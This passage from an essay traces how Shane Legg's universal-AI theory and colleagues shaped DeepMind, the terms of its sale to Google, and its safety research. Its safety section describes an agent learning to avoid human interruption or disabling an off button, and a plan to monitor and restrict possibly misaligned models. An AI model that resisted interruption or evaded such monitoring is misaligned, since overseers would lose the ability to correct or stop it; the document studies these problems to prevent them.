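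DeepMind didn't score its programs by Legg and Hutter's formula either. If the shortest description of *Pong* were 20 bits shorter than that of another game, *Pong* would count about a million times as much under the formula, leaving little reason to work on the other game. DeepMind kept working on the harder games until 2020, when a single program called Agent57 surpassed the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set.

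The evidence of influence is better for people than for algorithms. Several researchers from Legg's circle joined him:

| Researcher | Connection with IDSIA or universal AI | Work at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Daan Wierstra | IDSIA doctoral student who read drafts of Legg's thesis | One of the first employees, and a co-author of the 2013 Atari paper |
| Alex Graves | IDSIA researcher whom Legg thanks in the thesis | A co-author of the same paper |
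| Tom Schaul | IDSIA doctoral student who read drafts of Legg's thesis | Methods for choosing which past experiences a program should replay |
| Laurent Orseau | Co-author of the delusion-box paper | Agents that people can safely interrupt |
| Marcus Hutter | Inventor of AIXI and Legg's supervisor | Theory, from 2019 |

Wierstra, Graves and Schaul specialized mainly in neural networks and artificial evolution, which they had studied in Schmidhuber's group, so they brought mostly practical skill in training networks from Lugano. Orseau and Hutter brought universal AI. Legg recruited Hutter nine years after DeepMind's founding, and Hutter is still a senior staff researcher there, according to his home page.

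In 2011 Schaul, Schmidhuber and the games researcher Julian Togelius proposed a practical version of the universal intelligence measure that would test agents on a large sample of games. But the Atari test that DeepMind used came from the University of Alberta in Canada. One of its designers, Joel Veness, had led the work on approximating AIXI and later joined DeepMind too.

David Silver, who also co-authored that approximation, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The approximation and AlphaGo both use Monte Carlo tree search, but Veness and colleagues had borrowed the method from earlier Go programs, so its use in AlphaGo doesn't show that AlphaGo derives from AIXI.

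Universal AI seems to have influenced DeepMind mainly through Legg's choice of goal and colleagues. He had spent years arguing that intelligence means succeeding in many environments, and he joined a company that tried to build one program for many tasks. Hassabis wanted to build such a program for his own reasons, so the company might have had that goal without the theory.

### The conditions of the sale to Google

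DeepMind needed money to stay independent. In 2012 it joined an auction for the services of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who had just shown how well neural networks could recognise objects in photographs. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but he now decided that DeepMind had to sell.

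Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million, or $600 million by Hodson's account. The early investors made about fifty times what they had put in.

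The founders gave up a larger personal payout for these terms, which is good evidence that they took them seriously. Hodson's sources describe a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. All three founders reportedly had seats on the board.

If "whenever" means that the board's power begins only once DeepMind has AGI, somebody must decide when that has happened. Legg's test for minimal AGI is so demanding that a company could deploy very powerful models for years before one passed. The company might also have commercial reasons to deny that a model had passed.

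The board first met on 14 August 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page both attended. A few weeks earlier they had quarrelled over whether machines would destroy humanity, and they soon stopped speaking. By the end of the year Musk had helped to found OpenAI, a rival laboratory. Neither Google nor DeepMind would say who sat on the board, and no public record shows it blocking or changing a project. DeepMind's executives spent years seeking more autonomy, until Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023.

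Such arrangements had already proved fragile on a smaller scale. Suleyman had set up a panel of independent reviewers for DeepMind's health division, which handled hospital patients' records. Google created its own health division in November 2018 and absorbed DeepMind's, which ended the panel.

The military condition also failed. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* covers the resignation of Alex Turner, the safety researcher who argues that trained systems don't pursue reward. Turner says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for essentially anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. Since the merger, the laboratory that grew out of DeepMind has developed Google's main models, so Google would now have a weak defence if it replied that the condition covered only DeepMind's technology.

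Both conditions were weak because they were promises Google made to a company it then owned outright. After the sale, the people with the strongest interest in enforcing them worked for Google.

Hassabis still had informal influence. Hodson thought in 2019 that Hassabis could protect DeepMind, partly because its researchers were loyal to him and might leave if he did. That protection has weakened too. Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google at the end of 2019. In August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily control and become chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early days, now runs Google DeepMind and reports to Pichai. Neither Pichai's nor Hassabis's message to staff mentions Legg.

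### Legg's work on safety

Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist from the start and became chief AGI scientist after the merger. He has also led its technical AGI safety work. In job interviews, he talked about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He told TIME that many applicants found this "completely bonkers" and that he wanted to see how comfortable they were with it. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

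One early project, which newspapers called a "big red button" for switching off machines, drew directly on universal AI. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the underlying mathematics in *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016. They wanted to prevent a machine from learning to avoid interruptions.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Suppose, to add some numbers, that sorting earns 0.6 and fetching earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person stops the robot outside and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. Fetching then averages 0.5, and because the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task, it learns to stay indoors even in good weather.

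Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the robot learn the value of each action as though nobody will interrupt it in future. They proved that Q-learning, the method behind the Atari program, already does this in the long run, and that a related method needs only a small change. They also showed how to do it for a relative of AIXI, an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. Here the theory clearly contributed to DeepMind's safety research. But the remedy addresses only what interruptions teach an agent. People must still be able to reach the button, and the agent must not have disabled it for some other reason.

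The emphasis had changed by April 2025, when Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper whose authors include Legg, Turner and Tom Everitt, who had studied wireheading with Hutter in Canberra. It distinguishes four sources of harm: people misusing AI, AI knowingly acting against its developers' wishes, honest mistakes, and conflicts among many people and systems where nobody in particular is at fault. The paper deals mainly with the first two.

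It recommends countering misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, then protecting dangerous models from theft and limiting who can use them. It proposes two layers of defence against a model with bad aims. Developers first try to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. They then monitor the model and restrict its access, as they would with an untrustworthy employee, in case the training has failed.

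The plan in the 2025 paper does not depend on a theorem about AIXI. It resembles engineering more than mathematics, and it offers no proof that its layers of safeguards will work. In one respect it bears out Legg's doubts in 2011 about analysing the safety of unknown designs, because it assumes that AGI will resemble present systems. This assumption lets researchers test the proposals on those systems, but if AGI works very differently, much of the plan may have to change.

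Legg told TIME in 2023 that Google's first Gemini model would use much the same safety methods as other companies' models. He thought "more interesting" methods might become necessary one or two generations later. Gemini is now in its fourth generation, so by his timetable Google DeepMind should already need them.

### Did Legg bring the danger closer?

Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people who say they are most worried about AI are among those most determined to build it. Legg is a strong example. Within a year of founding DeepMind, he called AI his number one risk for the century, and in 2023 he signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

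Suleyman has said directly that he sees no contradiction, because the technology will bring huge benefits and the goal is to reduce its harms, not to stop or pause it. Legg has been less direct, but he is confident that the problem can be solved, and told TIME that "it may not be as hard as we think". He thinks later work has addressed many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists haven't updated their views to reflect this. If the problem is solved, he thinks a machine that is both very capable and ethical could make the world much better.

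That argument is about whether safe AGI is possible, and someone could accept it and still wish DeepMind had never started. In the same article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, argues that the risks Legg acknowledges justify halting development.

Whether Legg did harm depends on what would have happened without him. Suppose each extra year of preparation before AGI lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and DeepMind brought AGI forward by two years. Its safety work would then have to lower the chance by more than two points for DeepMind to have reduced the risk overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that having a safety team isn't a sufficient defence, because the team must achieve more than other researchers would have achieved with the extra time.

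Legg warned about an arms race in 2011, and there is some evidence that DeepMind's success helped to start one among companies within five years. Page decided to buy DeepMind after seeing its Atari program. Musk then helped to found OpenAI, partly out of anger at losing DeepMind to Google. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Each laboratory began with people who thought they could handle the technology more safely than the others.

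However, companies would have competed for AI researchers anyway. Hinton achieved his 2012 results without DeepMind, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding for him before anybody bought DeepMind. Better neural networks and cheaper computers would probably have drawn in large companies within a few years. The strongest part of the objection therefore concerns the founders' beliefs. They justified starting early by saying that careful people should be in charge, but within about four years they had sold the company and were relying on a board to keep careful people in charge.

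### What came from California

In his thesis, Legg calls the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, "perhaps the premier organisation" working on safe and beneficial AI. Burden and colleagues explain in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) that the institute first aimed to build a safe superintelligence itself, and only later studied the dangers of advanced AI in general. By 2008 it was based in California. Legg mentions its 2007 conference, where Thiel and Ray Kurzweil spoke, as a sign that people were starting to take the subject seriously. He also notes that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

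The institute in turn listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings, because AIXI was then the only comprehensive mathematical theory of superintelligence. Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether the theory could help researchers study the safety of intelligent machines.

The mathematics didn't come from the institute. Solomonoff published his theory in the 1960s, and Legg wrote about it in Auckland four years before the institute existed. Swiss public money paid for his doctorate, and the institute's prize came after he had finished it. The institute's influence is visible in the last chapter of the thesis, where he discusses what superintelligent machines would mean for humanity, though he took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good's 1965 paper.

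DeepMind depended on Californian contacts and money much more than the theory did. Hassabis might not have met Thiel without the institute's founder and its conference, and Thiel supplied most of the company's first £2 million. Other investors might have replaced him, but in 2010 few people wanted to fund AGI.

These connections matter to a well-known criticism of AGI research. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that a cluster of movements is driving the race to build AGI. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace it to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, it leads people to pursue an imagined utopia while neglecting the harm that AI does now. Globaia's summary of Torres's account lists Yudkowsky, Thiel and the Estonian programmer Jaan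 Tallinn as figures in the rationalist movement.

DeepMind's early history supports part of this account. Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel, the first major investor, and Tallinn was an early investor and adviser. Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI" with Legg, wrote a book called *A Cosmist Manifesto*. The account fits the company's other origins less well. Hassabis came to AGI through chess, video games and the study of memory, and Hutter through physics and the theory of prediction.

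Critics of the account also object that it groups together people who disagree about fundamental matters. Musk and Page, for example, were both rich technologists who expected superintelligence, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether humans should remain in charge. Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best one winning, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Legg and Schmidhuber came out of the same small institute and disagree almost as sharply. A defender could answer that rival members of a movement still share its assumptions, and that both sides in these quarrels assumed AGI was coming and was worth building.

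The charge about eugenics has a small basis in Legg and Hutter's work. One of the definitions of intelligence they reviewed comes from a statement signed by 52 experts and published in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book that discussed racial differences in IQ scores. But they didn't adopt that definition's list of abilities, and their formula contains nothing about human groups or inheritance. The history of intelligence testing is a good reason to be careful about ranking people with such a formula, but it doesn't affect whether a theorem about AIXI is true.
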